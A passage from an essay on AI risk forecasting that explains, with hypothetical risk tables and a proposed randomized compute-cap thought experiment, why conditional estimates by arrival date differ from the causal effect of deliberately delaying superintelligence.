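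### Late arrival and deliberate delay

The obvious question to ask a panel is how likely catastrophe would be if superintelligence arrived by 2030, and how likely if it arrived ten years later. Even if accurate, these conditional estimates might not show whether anyone should delay AI. That would require a causal estimate, which compares what would happen if people slowed AI down with what would happen in the same world if they didn't.

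The estimated risk if superintelligence arrives late can differ from the estimated risk if a slowdown delays it, because nobody knows how hard superintelligence is to build. If it arrives late without a slowdown, it was probably hard to build, and that difficulty may make it more or less dangerous regardless of the date. As a hypothetical example, suppose a forecaster thinks superintelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to build, and that in the hard case developers have to understand their systems much better before they succeed, so the result is safer.

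| | Superintelligence is easy to build | Superintelligence is hard to build |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Arrival without a slowdown | 2030 | 2040 |
| Risk without a slowdown | 30% | 10% |
| Risk if a slowdown adds ten years | 27% | 10% |

The forecaster would correctly estimate a 30 percent risk of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives in 2030 and a 10 percent risk if it arrives in 2040. A ten-year delay removes three points of risk in the easy case and none in the hard case, so the overall risk falls from 20 percent to 18.5, much less than the 20-point difference between those estimates. If people hold back an easily built superintelligence until 2040, it still has a 27 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

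The error can also go the other way. Suppose the hard case is more dangerous because chips accumulate while researchers look for a missing idea, as Shulman and Sandberg expected. If the risk is 20 percent in the easy case and 30 percent in the hard case, late arrival looks ten points worse than early arrival. But if the two cases are equally likely, and a slowdown cuts the easy-case risk to 15 percent without changing the hard-case risk, slowing down still reduces the overall risk from 25 percent to 22.5 percent.

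Asking about a policy instead of a date doesn't fully solve the problem. Governments are most likely to slow AI after a frightening accident, and accidents are more common if AI is hard to control. A forecaster might reasonably expect more danger in worlds where governments impose a slowdown, even if the slowdown itself reduces the risk, just as people in hospital are more likely to die than people at home even when treatment helps them.

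Comparing forecasters with one another does not show the effect of delay either. If those who expect superintelligence soonest also give the highest risks, both opinions may come from a belief that AI will rapidly improve itself. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. If the two groups also gave different estimates of risk, the difference could reflect that disagreement rather than any effect of delay.

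A panel could get closer to a causal estimate by asking forecasters to imagine that the United States and China draw lots on 1 January 2027 to decide whether to cap training compute at its current level for three years. Each forecaster would estimate the chance of catastrophe by 2100 if the draw imposes the cap and if it doesn't. Because the decision is random, forecasters could infer nothing from it about how hard AI is to build or control, and the 2100 end date leaves time for most postponed catastrophes to happen. The AI Futures Project's estimates of 75 and 40 percent already have roughly this form, since they are for the same takeoff with and without regulation.
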